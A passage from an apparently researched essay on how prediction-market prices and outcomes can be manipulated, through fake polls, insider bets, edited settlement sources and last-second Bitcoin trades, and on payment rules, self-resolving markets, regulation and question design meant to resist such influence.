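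A manipulator can also try to move a price without trading, by spreading false information. In September 2026, a 21-year-old man released fake polls on several races, and the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, shared one that favoured her. Kalshi said its markets barely reacted. People who knew about the company's inquiry told NPR that it had found no bets by the man on those races, so the hoax doesn't seem to have been an attempt to make money.

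Even a lasting false price matters only if the event responds to it. If the slope of f in a close, heavily covered election is between −0.15 and +0.25, keeping a candidate's price 5 cents too high until election day would change the real chance of winning by between −0.75 and +1.25 points, so the manipulator couldn't be sure the money was helping. In races with little coverage, where $100 can move the price, the slope is probably close to zero because few voters see the odds. A thin market becomes more dangerous if a campaign or broadcaster quotes its odds to a large audience. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, reports concerns that candidates could use favourable odds to raise money or win endorsements.

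### Managers who distrust the price

Suspicion of manipulation can make a price less useful even if nobody has manipulated it. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, eight participants traded contracts on which of three possible states was true. Four of them knew that one of the false states was false, and the other four knew that the other one was, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. Four managers then saw the prices at which contracts had traded and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points from a policy that matched the true state, lost 400 from one that didn't, and gained 100 from the status quo. In some periods, two of the traders would gain 1,000 points if the managers chose one particular wrong policy.

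Following the market was better than keeping the status quo if the highest-priced state was the true one more than 62.5% of the time. Without manipulators, it was the true one in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, it was the true one in 75% of markets if everyone knew they were there, and in 68% if the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. So managers would have gained on average by always following the prices.

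They often did not. When there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, they gave up 37% of what they could have earned from the policy. When manipulators were present, managers earned less on average than if they had ignored the market and kept the status quo every time. Each market lasted only two minutes, and the managers had no other information about the true state. A real official with other evidence might have better reasons to disagree with a price.

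Other laboratory markets have given conflicting results on whether manipulation makes prices less accurate. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, other traders anticipated the manipulators' bias and allowed for it, so prices remained accurate. In a later model by Hanson and Oprea, manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because the money they lose attracts better-informed traders. But in a 2013 experiment described by Choo and colleagues, manipulators made prices completely uninformative, and the forecasts of inexperienced observers who used those prices were negatively correlated with the truth.

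In theory, manipulation is easiest in decision markets that refund bets on rejected options. A trader can push down an option's price, cause the decision-maker to reject it, and get the money back. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports an online experiment in which traders did this only when they were alone in the market, could move the price far enough, and knew or strongly expected that the decision would follow the price. Adding a second trader made manipulation riskier and eliminated it.

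### Changing the event or the record

Before Coinbase's earnings call on 30 October 2025, traders bet on which words the cryptocurrency company's executives would use. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that he had been following the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". He changed the outcome because the market existed. There is no sign that he had bet on the words, but if he had told a friend his plan in advance, the friend could easily have made money.

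In 2026, the former congressman George Santos bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, and he could win the bet by staying away. If he had already decided to stay away for other reasons, he only used inside knowledge, but if the bet influenced his decision, he changed the outcome. The trade would look the same in both cases.

Michigan Public also lists cases that are easier to classify. President Trump's teleprompter operator profited from bets on the president's prepared remarks, and a special forces soldier bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Both apparently knew the outcome in advance, and nothing suggests that their bets changed it.

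Candidates who bet on themselves can influence the result, but they already have strong reasons to try to win. According to Axios' *Kalshi suspends Democratic U.S. House candidate for bet on own primary race* (2026), Matt Klein bet $50 on his own victory and said he was curious. A $50 bet adds almost nothing to a candidate's reasons to campaign. A large bet on losing would be more worrying, because deliberately losing an election is easier than winning one.

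A candidate might also encourage supporters to bet on the campaign, which would give them a financial reason to vote. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, told Levy that this would be easier in a small election, perhaps one decided by about 100 votes, though the bets would have to be large enough to matter to the bettors.

A bettor can also alter the record that settles the question rather than the event itself. In November 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the question relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War. Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The institute called the edit unauthorised and removed it. Whatever the motive, the edit could have decided the bets without any movement at the front. Similarly, someone could win a bet on the day's highest temperature by holding a lighter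 near the official thermometer.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, trading began on a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opened every five minutes. A trader who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up to its starting level. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this kind of trading in records from Polymarket and from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

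Once the contract was trading, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%, relative to the rest of the window and to the months before such contracts existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows where Polymarket's price was still between 40 and 60 cents, when a small change in Bitcoin's price could decide the result. In the ten seconds after those windows ended, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its final movement, compared with about a tenth in other windows. A movement caused by real news should have reversed less.

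The researchers then classified about a tenth of the windows (1,613 of 16,073) as manipulated, choosing those where the final burst of trading was largest compared with earlier trading in the same window. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Favourite's probability ten seconds before the close | Underdog's wins when the burst backed it | Underdog's wins in normal windows |
|---|---|---|
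| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

These figures don't prove on their own that anyone intended to change the result. Important news in the last ten seconds could also cause heavy trading and a surprising winner. Market makers who have sold contracts might also buy Bitcoin to hedge against a rise in its price. Dai and colleagues reply that once one side is over 90% likely to win, the contract's value barely changes with Bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to hedge. They also found that market makers' exposure built up gradually during a window, while the Bitcoin trades came at the very end.

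The strongest evidence against both explanations came after 14 August, when Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the extra trading in closely balanced windows disappeared, although news presumably kept arriving as before. While Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on a single price, its trading rose only 7% at the close, with no detectable reversal afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move so far from its starting price that one push can't change the outcome.

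The researchers identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 wallets. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The profit figure probably includes gains by some lucky gamblers, because the only wallets counted were those that had made at least $2,000 in those windows. Luck could also explain why the group roughly broke even in other windows. The figure also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades.

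Using the same test, the researchers picked out 921 wallets from the 79 days before the rule change. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during that period, but only $8,000 in such windows in the 79 days after 60-second averaging began. Some of that fall would be expected if part of their earlier profit was luck. But bursts of the same size also stopped helping the underdog after the change, and that result doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the wallets.

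In the windows where a push succeeded, Bitcoin's price did finish on the other side of the line. Polymarket therefore settled those contracts correctly under its own rules, even though a trader had moved the price to get that result.

### When changing an event pays

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. Raising the event's probability by Δ adds N × Δ dollars to the expected payout, so this is profitable if it costs less than that. With 50,000 contracts, each percentage point adds $500.

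A trader who starts with no contracts has to buy them first, and each purchase raises the price. Suppose the price starts at the event's true probability and rises by one cent for every D contracts bought. The trader does best by buying until the price equals the probability that the event will have after the intervention. This takes 100 × D × Δ contracts, with an average expected profit of Δ/2 on each. The most that the trader can expect to make, before paying for the intervention, is therefore

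50 × D × Δ².

The intervention breaks even if it costs exactly this much. D is about 38 in a thin midterm market where $100 moves the price from 50 to 55 cents, and it was about 31,700 in the Vance market.

| Increase in the event's probability | Break-even cost in the thin market | Break-even cost in the Vance market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.19 | about $160 |
| 10 points | $19 | about $16,000 |
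| 50 points | $475 | about $400,000 |

The break-even cost grows with the square of the trader's influence, so a small influence on a large event is worth very little. For example, $160 would not fund a national campaign. But someone who can decide an event alone, such as whether to attend a speech, might make several hundred dollars even in a thin market. The calculation assumes that the market stays equally deep as the price rises. If other traders notice the buying and stop selling, the profit will be smaller.

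Bitcoin's price is expensive to move for long, but a trader only had to move it for a few seconds and could try in any of the day's 288 five-minute windows. The 821 wallets together made an average of $5,096 on Polymarket per manipulated window. In their test of the hedging explanation, Dai and colleagues put net Bitcoin buying in the final ten seconds at roughly $1.7 million. If a push required that much, the manipulators could have lost 0.3% on buying and reselling the Bitcoin and still broken even. By comparison, Bitcoin's price typically moved by less than 0.07% over a full window.

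The same problem can arise inside a company. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled employees who trade on an outcome they can also influence, and worked out how much they would manipulate it and how that would affect prices. In a market on whether a product will launch on time, some employees will profit from an on-time launch and others from a delay. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because one employee can usually delay a launch more easily than speed it up.

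### Payments that don't reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, asked how to pay forecasters without giving them a reason to cause harm. Suppose an employee forecasts a 30% chance that the product will launch on time. The Brier penalty is 0.49 if it launches on time and 0.09 if it doesn't, so a delay would reduce the employee's penalty by 0.40.

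The company can remove this incentive by adding a bonus of one point if the launch is on time. Like the bonuses in the newspaper example, this bonus doesn't discourage honest reporting by anyone who cannot affect the outcome. For a forecast p, the employee now receives 1 − (1 − p)² if the launch is on time and −p² if it is late. The difference is 2p, which is never negative, so the employee never gains from a delay. A smaller bonus would not remove the incentive for every forecast. With a bonus of half a point, an employee who forecast a 10% chance of an on-time launch would still gain 0.3 points from a delay.

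This protection can be expensive. Some scoring systems pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast, so the limit on the total cost doesn't depend on how many people take part. But if any employee could sabotage the launch, each needs a separate bonus. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, preventing harmful incentives among n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as an ordinary scheme. If a point is worth $100, the bonuses for 100 employees could cost $10,000, while the ordinary scheme would cost at most $100.

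A company can afford this for a small group whose members can all affect a project. A public exchange can't do the same by paying bonuses, because for every contract that pays if a bank survives, someone else gains if it fails. The organiser also has to know which outcome is harmful, which is clear for a bank failure but not for an election.

### Rules and bans

US law requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets, reaffirmed this requirement for event contracts in 2026. They argue that contracts like the five-minute Bitcoin bet raise the concern behind this rule. The Commodity Exchange Act also prohibits manipulating a contract's price, and the Commission's rules against fraud cover some trading on confidential information, such as when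 a trader misuses it in breach of a duty.

The Commission can prohibit contracts on certain subjects, including war, terrorism and assassination, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the Commission should also ban election contracts on this ground. *When Predictions Become News* makes the narrower proposal that regulators state explicitly that the law covers attempts to distort election prices in order to sway public opinion or media coverage.

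Half of US states broadly ban betting on elections. In September 2026, courts were still considering whether states could regulate or ban prediction markets under their gambling laws. Some election officials were acting on their own. Pennsylvania election workers must already swear not to bet on the election, and the elections director of Delaware County asked the county's election board to add prediction market trading to the oath.

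Kalshi bars candidates and political staff from trading on their own races, and says it has blocked dozens of people who tried to trade on inside information. It suspended Klein. It also fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican congressional candidate in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years. Such bans are harder to enforce on Polymarket's main platform outside the United States, where people can trade anonymously with cryptocurrency. Even on Kalshi, a candidate could ask a friend to place the bet.

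A ban on insiders would not have prevented Armstrong from reading out his list of words, since he didn't need to place a bet to do it. It also would not have stopped the Bitcoin traders, who needed only enough money to move the price for a few seconds.

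## Questions settled by the forecasts themselves

A bettor who edits a map or heats a thermometer interferes with the outside fact that settles a question. A self-resolving question instead takes its answer from the forecasts made on it. This helps when an outside answer would be slow, expensive or impossible to get. A forecast about the climate in 2100 takes decades to check, a randomised trial of a policy may cost millions of dollars, and nobody can ever check whether Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if Russia had not interfered.

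Even when the outcome will eventually be known, traders in long-term markets lose interest, and they could earn more by investing their money elsewhere. Play money solves only the second problem. An earlier proposal was to settle such a market at the price of a separate market open only to experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, object that an organiser who already knows who the experts are has less need of a market.

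### The beauty contest

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that they are guessing too. Keynes called this "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

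A market can also settle its own question if it pays each contract its own closing price. If everybody expects the market to close at 30 cents, a contract is worth 30 cents, and nobody gains by paying more or accepting less. The same is true at 80 cents. In effect f(p) = p, so every price is a fixed point, and the payment rule gives traders no reason to prefer the one that matches the evidence.

In such a market, a trader with private information profits only if the other traders come to agree with her before the market closes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) gives the example of someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war the next day. She could make a fortune in an ordinary market, but in a beauty contest she should keep quiet, since the other forecasters don't know about the plan.

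A trader can also profit by making the last trade. Suppose the price rises by one cent for every 100 contracts bought, and she pushes it from 40 to 60 cents just before the close. She pays about $1,000 for 2,000 contracts, which then pay her 60 cents each, or $1,200. If the true probability was 40%, the same trade in an ordinary market would lose her $200 on average.

### What happened when people tried it

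Manifold's users have created many markets of this kind. The site's guide to them, *Self-resolving*, concludes that they are generally a bad idea and that many experiments have demonstrated this, though it gives no figures. It recommends settling subjective questions with a poll instead. It also says that market creators have had reasonable results on low-stakes questions by promising to override the price if it looks manipulated, but that manipulation can be hard to distinguish from a sincere bet.

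Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams are more optimistic. They argue that traders who want to coordinate need something that all of them will notice, and that the only obvious candidate is the question itself. They therefore expect traders to adopt a convention of answering the question as if the truth would settle it, which they call the "face value" hypothesis. They point out that stock traders' returns also depend on later prices, yet those traders still study companies' finances. The comparison is imperfect, because a share can pay dividends whatever other traders think of it.

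They tested the hypothesis in July 2017 with six people, four students in England and two professionals in Australia. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same virtual urn. Once a minute, for five minutes, participants learned the colour of a ball drawn at random. The ordinary market paid according to the urn's true contents, and the self-resolving market paid according to its own closing price. To discourage last-second trades, the researchers closed the markets at a random moment one to two minutes after the fifth draw and didn't tell anyone about this window.

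| | Ordinary markets | Self-resolving markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the closing price | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| The same, without round 9 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Rounds in which this market was closer to the truth | 6 | 4 |

Almost all of the self-resolving markets' advantage comes from round 9, when 28% of the balls in the urn were black. The ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one at 24%. In the other nine rounds, the two types of market were about equally accurate, and their closing prices differed by about 10 percentage points on average.

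The researchers accept that ten rounds are too few for statistical conclusions. They told traders in the self-resolving markets that the price represented the market's judgement given the draws, which may have encouraged the result. Afterwards, only four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two payment rules differed. Nobody had a reason to push the price in either direction, and the researchers suspect that even slight signs of manipulation could destroy the convention.

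In a follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) again found practically equal accuracy in ordinary and self-resolving markets. Prices in matched markets of the two kinds also moved together more closely than prices in randomly paired markets.

Researchers ran a market on whether published experiments would replicate, and it correctly predicted about 75% of the outcomes. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the traders had believed they were in an ordinary market, so the result is not evidence for or against self-resolving markets. The review finds no other reason to expect a self-resolving market to work, and considers it a bubble with no fundamental value.

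Polymarket already runs a version with real money, in which holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on how questions resolve. Voters on the losing side forfeit cryptocurrency to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that the most natural answer for voters to converge on is the correct one. That is plausible when the facts are clear, but most disputes arise when the facts or rules are unclear. Manifold's guide mentions a couple of cases in which the vote produced the wrong resolution.

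### Questions about another question's forecast

Some questions ask what a site's forecast on a different question will be on a given date. They depend on an outside fact, the other question's forecast, so they only look self-resolving. *manifold baseline curated v0*, a collection of Manifold questions, includes one from May 2023 that would resolve "yes" if the site's market on Joe Biden becoming the 2024 Democratic nominee was above 90% at two of three set times on 22 May. Traders in that market were betting on the real nomination, so they had a reason to correct the price if it was wrong.

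Someone who had bet on the price could still try to push it above 90% when it is checked, as traders did with Bitcoin's price. Checking it at several set times makes this more expensive. The question would be self-resolving if it asked about its own forecast, or if the nomination market were settled at its own closing price.

If forecasters use their information well, today's forecast is the best guess of next month's, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. More generally, someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance should expect a better-informed person who knows everything she knows to say 40% on average. A later forecast can therefore be used to settle a question in place of the actual outcome.

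### Paying forecasters by a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, built a payment rule on this idea. Forecasters arrive one at a time, each with some private information, and make one forecast after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows whether she will be the last. The organiser pays each forecaster, except the last few, for improving on the previous forecast, as judged by the final forecast. The last few receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrived after their forecasts to judge them by.

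If the previous forecast was p₀, the forecaster reports p and the final forecast is r, her payment is

r × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

This is the improvement in her logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r. If she could not affect r, her best report would be her expected value of r.

An organiser who wants to score about 20 forecasters and pay the last 10 a flat fee would stop the market with probability 1/30 after each forecast. Each participant then has about a 71% chance of being scored.

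But she can affect r, because later forecasters see her report and believe it. Suppose a market starts at 50%, and Maya has a private clue that moves her estimate either down to 40% or up to 90%. Everybody knows these two possibilities, but only Maya knows which clue she has. Noah forecasts next, with a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. The market then stops, and the organiser scores Maya against Noah's forecast, paying $100 per point.

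Maya's clue is the weak one, so her honest estimate is 40%. If she reports it, Noah raises his estimate to 61% when his clue is "yes" and lowers it to 22% when it is "no". Maya expects his estimate to average 40%, and her expected payment is $2.

If Maya reports 90% instead, Noah believes she has the strong clue and reports either 95% or 79%. Given what she knows, his report averages 87%. Misleading him about her clue raises her expected payment to $30.

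Now suppose Olga, and perhaps others, forecast after Noah. Each has an independent clue as good as his, and the organiser scores Maya against whoever forecasts last.

| Forecasters after Maya | Average final forecast if she reports 90% | Her expected payment for reporting 90% | Her expected payment for reporting 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | $30 | $2 |
| 2 | 83% | $21 | $2 |
| 3 | 79% | $12 | $2 |
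| 4 | 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 5 | 72% | −$3 | $2 |

Each new clue tends to pull the final forecast back towards the truth. Honesty earns the same however many people follow, but the lie earns less as more people follow and loses money once there are five.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that this happens in general under their assumptions. If enough forecasters come between each scored forecaster and the end of the market, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that someone who expects everyone else to be honest and to believe the earlier forecasts does strictly worse by lying. The number needed depends mostly on how weak the forecasters' clues can be, and it can be large because the theorem covers the worst case. For Maya's market, the formula gives about 80, although five would be enough to keep her honest.

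### What the theorem assumes

All forecasters must start from the same beliefs and know what clues the others might have, so that Noah can work back from Maya's 40% to the clue behind it. People who disagree about how the world works don't start from the same beliefs. Brown and McCormick considered using the method to judge whether one claim is relevant to another, and they worried most about the assumption of shared starting beliefs. They imagine two groups with different starting beliefs. If the final forecaster comes from one group and ignores the other, members of the ignored group lose money by being honest, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

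The clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. Ten later forecasters who have all read the same article have only one clue between them, so they do little to correct a lie. Ordinary prediction markets also need this condition to guarantee honesty. The theorem further requires each clue to have a minimum strength. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's clue leads to a forecast of 49% or 99%, while the next person's clue changes the odds by only 1%. If all later forecasters had clues this weak, it would take tens of thousands of forecasters to make falsely claiming 99% unprofitable.

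Brown and McCormick add that the method has to count people, not trades. On an anonymous exchange, one person could make all of the last ten trades, and the final forecast would contain little independent information. They also point out that the theorem assumes forecasters don't care about the outcome and that forecasts don't affect it. If forecasts affected the event, later forecasters would include that effect in their estimates, and an early forecaster could again gain by making the event more predictable.

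Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the method on real forecasters, and they call such tests the most important next step. Experiments with related methods that pay people for agreeing with each other have given mixed results.

### Agreement without information

Honest reporting is one equilibrium in Maya's market, but there is another in which everyone repeats the starting forecast of 50%, whatever their clues. If Maya reports 40% instead, the final forecast will still be 50%, and she will lose $2. She therefore does better by repeating 50%, and so does everyone after her.

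Srinivasan and colleagues cannot remove the equilibrium in which forecasters repeat the previous forecast, but their rule makes it unattractive. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing because they haven't improved it, while an honest forecaster expects to earn something. If forecasters were instead paid more for closer agreement, they could easily earn money by repeating a number.

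The first forecaster is an exception. If everybody agrees in advance to report 90% in a market that starts at 50%, the first one earns $37 and the others earn nothing. She could share the money with them outside the market, but the theorem doesn't cover such payments. The equilibrium is also unattractive only to people who want money from the market. A company that wants a harmless-looking forecast about its product might pay forecasters much more than $2 each to keep repeating it.

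Judging everybody by a single final forecast prevents forecasters from profiting by alternating between 0% and 100%. They could do this if the organiser, to pay people sooner, judged each forecast by the one made a fixed, even number of places later. Each forecast would then earn an unlimited payment, because it would completely reverse the previous one and match the one used to judge it.

Peter McCluskey has criticised markets that pay their own closing price since his 2008 review of a book that proposed them. He objected that other traders have no reliable reward for undoing a manipulator's trades. He regards the newer method as an important improvement. If M of the N traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is only about M/N, although earlier false reports can still mislead an honest final forecaster.

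McCluskey thinks the method helps most when evidence will keep improving but never settle the question. His example is whether a social media site should have suppressed claims in 2020 that COVID came from a laboratory. A forecaster today would probably give a wiser answer than one in 2020, so it would have been useful to pay people in 2020 for predicting today's answer. The method adds needless complexity if the truth will soon be obvious, and it cannot help if later forecasters will know no more than earlier ones. A market that used the method to forecast whether AI will destroy humanity could reward people for anticipating gradual evidence of danger, but it would underestimate the chance of a catastrophe that came without warning.

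### Checking a random fraction against the truth

If finding the true answer is possible but expensive, the organiser can check a few questions chosen at random. Suppose there are 100 questions, each needing a trial that costs $1 million. After trading closes, the organiser picks five at random, runs those trials, pays the bets on them as usual and refunds all bets on the other 95. The trials cost $5 million instead of $100 million. Traders still do best by following the evidence, since their bets count only when a trial settles them, and nobody profits from pushing the closing price.

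Manifold's guide recommends this method but warns that it makes good forecasts less profitable. With a 5% chance of a check, a trader who buys at 60 cents when the true probability is 80% expects to gain one cent per contract instead of 20 cents, which may not cover the cost of her research. The organiser could multiply the payments by 20 when a check happens, but this would make them erratic, like the weighted scores in decision markets.

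The organiser could instead settle the unchecked questions at their closing prices. In theory, even a small chance of a check then leaves only one equilibrium price. If the true probability is 80% and the market closes at p, a contract is worth 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × p on average, which equals p only when p is 80%. But traders have little incentive to move the price towards 80%. At 60 cents, a contract is worth 61 cents, so a small fee would be enough to keep the price where it is. A last-second trade could also be profitable again, because 95% of the payout would depend on the closing price.

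Random checks could also support the method of Srinivasan and colleagues. McCluskey finds its assumption of honest traders more reasonable if there is even a very small chance that the truth will settle the question. But a small chance does little to break up an agreement to repeat 50%. If Maya has a 5% chance of being scored against the truth and the others keep repeating 50%, her best report is 49.5%, and her expected gain is half a cent.

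## Designing questions that influence cannot easily spoil

The payment rules discussed so far deal with influence after the question is written. The question writer can often prevent the problem earlier by choosing who sees the forecast, which event the question covers and which source settles it.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to avoid harmful self-fulfilling or "self-negating" effects, where the site's combined forecast could influence the event. Metaculus acknowledges that such effects are hard to assess and weighs the risk of each question against the benefit of asking it. By that standard, a question about a run on a named bank is harder to approve than one about tomorrow's traffic.

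### Keeping the forecast from its audience

A forecast can't change an event if nobody who could affect the event sees the forecast. Metaculus hides its Community Prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) for a while after a question opens. This is meant to stop the first few forecasts from swaying later ones, so it does little to stop the forecast from affecting the event. Suppose a site hides its forecast of a bank's failure for the first three days of a 30-day question. Depositors still have 27 days to react, so even someone who forecasts on the first day should allow for their reaction.

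Metaculus can also score users only on the forecast they have in place at a set time, which its *Scores FAQ* calls a spot score. By default, that time is when the Community Prediction appears. Spot scoring removes the reward for copying the crowd, but it has no effect on depositors.

To keep a forecast from affecting the event, forecasters have to keep it secret until its audience can no longer respond. For an election, that means until the polls close. In the bank example, the correct public forecast was a 20% chance of failure. If that chance would be 10% with no forecast published, secrecy halves the risk. But a depositor deciding whether to move her savings would then learn the forecast too late to use it.

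Keeping a forecast within a closed group limits its influence but doesn't remove it. Metaculus lets a user share a private question with up to 19 others, and a bank supervisor could use a similar group to get warnings about a bank without alarming its depositors. The supervisor might then rescue the bank, so the group should make one forecast assuming a rescue and another assuming none. A small group also lacks information that outsiders have. If its forecast leaks, depositors may find it more frightening than one on a public website, because they'll assume the supervisor has inside information.

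Exchanges such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold can't hide their prices, because traders need them. Kalshi also publishes its order books, the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell. But exchanges and broadcasters can choose which number to show a mass audience. *When Predictions Become News* proposes that broadcasters ignore thinly traded markets and that exchanges pause trading after sharp, unexplained price movements. It also recommends displaying an average price, weighted by time or trading volume, instead of the price of the last trade.

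Weighting prices by time protects better against a short push than weighting them by volume. Suppose someone pushes JD Vance's price from 30 to 33 cents and other traders reverse the move within nine seconds. The time-weighted average for that hour rises by less than 0.01 cents. If the manipulator buys at an average of 31.5 cents, and those purchases make up half of the hour's trading while the rest takes place at 30 cents, the volume-weighted average rises by 0.75 cents.

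### Making the event hard to change

Metaculus asks question writers to imagine stakes high enough for someone to interfere with the event. If the interference would be illegal or harmful, the writer should normally drop the question, though moderators can make exceptions when the public interest is clear.

Events that one person controls are the easiest to change. In March 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that contracts may carry a heightened risk of manipulation when one person or a small group decides the outcome, as with bets on a referee's decisions (JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). The staff gave the same warning about contracts on injuries to individual players and on physical fights (Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets*, 2026). The Commission later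 proposed rules that would generally allow contracts on final scores and on players' overall statistics (Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*).

Kalshi now gives proposed markets a risk score. The score is lower when a broad process or physical measurement decides the outcome, and higher when one person or a secretive group does. Kalshi may reject a risky market if it is also unimportant. For other risky markets, it collects information about traders' jobs and screens out likely insiders.

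Both large exchanges also ban some people from trading. Kalshi excludes anyone with "any influence, direct or indirect" on the outcome, which, read literally, would keep every eligible voter out of an election market. Polymarket's rule is narrower. It excludes people whose authority or influence is enough to affect the outcome, so ordinary voters can trade. Neither ban identifies a trader who buys contracts and then looks for a way to influence the event.

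Someone might also tamper with the source. Kalshi has barred employees of the organisations that supply its results from trading, including those of the academy that awards the Oscars. Metaculus asks moderators to check whether a question is about what a source will report or about the true answer. It assumes the true answer unless the author says otherwise, and it asks for fallback sources. If a question is about who holds a Ukrainian town and a map is only evidence, an administrator can ignore an unauthorised edit to the map. But traders may then dispute the administrator's judgement or try to influence it. If the question is about a measurement, its author can avoid this problem by using the median of three independent sources, so that a cheat has to corrupt two of them.

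Metaculus also discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague language, which leads to arguments about the resolution. Following this advice would also avoid bets that a speaker can settle by reading out a list of words, as Coinbase's chief executive did.

Question writers should prefer quantities that a short disturbance barely changes. Someone who uses a lighter to raise a thermometer's reading by 10°C for five minutes can easily set the day's maximum, but adds only about 0.03°C to the day's average. Polymarket applied the same principle when it began settling its Bitcoin contract on a 60-second average. Averaging can't protect a question about whether a bank closes, because that happens once or not at all.

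A cap on each trader's position limits what anyone can gain by interfering. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project, sets the limit at $500. At a price of 50 cents, $500 buys 1,000 contracts, so raising the event's probability by 10 points is worth $100. At 5 cents, it buys 10,000 contracts, and the same 10 points are worth $1,000. A cap in dollars is therefore weakest for unlikely events, such as the failure of a sound bank. A cap on the number of contracts doesn't have this weakness.

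Caps also limit what an honest trader can earn by correcting a false price. Still, Vincent reports in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that the Iowa markets beat the polls 74% of the time between 1988 and 2004, so election forecasts can be accurate even with a low cap. A cap works only if the exchange checks identities, because otherwise one person can open ten accounts.

### Asking how people would react

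Sometimes the organiser wants to know about the influence itself, or a forecast is too useful to hide. The forecaster should then at least state whether the forecast assumes publication. For the nervous bank, 10% is correct if nobody publishes a forecast, and 20% is correct if somebody publishes that number. A reader who doesn't know which case a forecaster is assuming could easily mistake a correct forecast for an error.

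An organiser who wants more detail can privately ask forecasters for several points on the response function, such as the chance of the event if the published forecast is 20%, 50% or 80%. Suppose they answer 28%, 43% and 70%. Joining the first two answers with a straight line gives 36% as the forecast that would still be correct after publication. The organiser can publish that number and withhold the other answers until the question closes, since readers could react to those too.

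Three answers can also show that several correct forecasts exist. For the newspaper whose bank had correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, accurate answers for forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would be about 16%, 48% and 82%. The curve is therefore below the diagonal at the first two values and above it at the third. If it is continuous, it must meet the diagonal at or below 20%, between 50% and 80%, and at or above 80%. A straight line between the last two answers crosses the diagonal at about 66%, six points above the correct forecast of 60%, so the organiser would need to ask about more values to locate the middle crossing.

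The answers are hard to check. If the organiser publishes a forecast of 36%, nobody learns what would have happened if the published forecast had been 80%. Choosing the published forecast at random from 20%, 50% and 80% would give every answer some chance of being tested, as in a decision market, but the organiser would be publishing numbers that the forecasters believe are false.

Metaculus's conditional questions, which annul whichever branch doesn't happen, aren't well suited to this purpose. For example, an author could ask whether a bank will fail if the site's forecast goes above 50%. That condition would depend on another Metaculus question, which the site's checklist discourages. The answer would also be misleading, because forecasts usually rise when a bank is already in trouble.

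### Publishing at random

Random publication separates the effect of a forecast from the reasons behind it. A traffic agency could forecast jams every morning and toss a coin to decide whether to publish the forecast. Suppose jams form on 70% of the mornings when it withholds a high forecast and on 50% of those when it publishes one. With about 90 mornings of each kind, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should randomise by morning rather than by road, because drivers who avoid one road may cause a jam on another.

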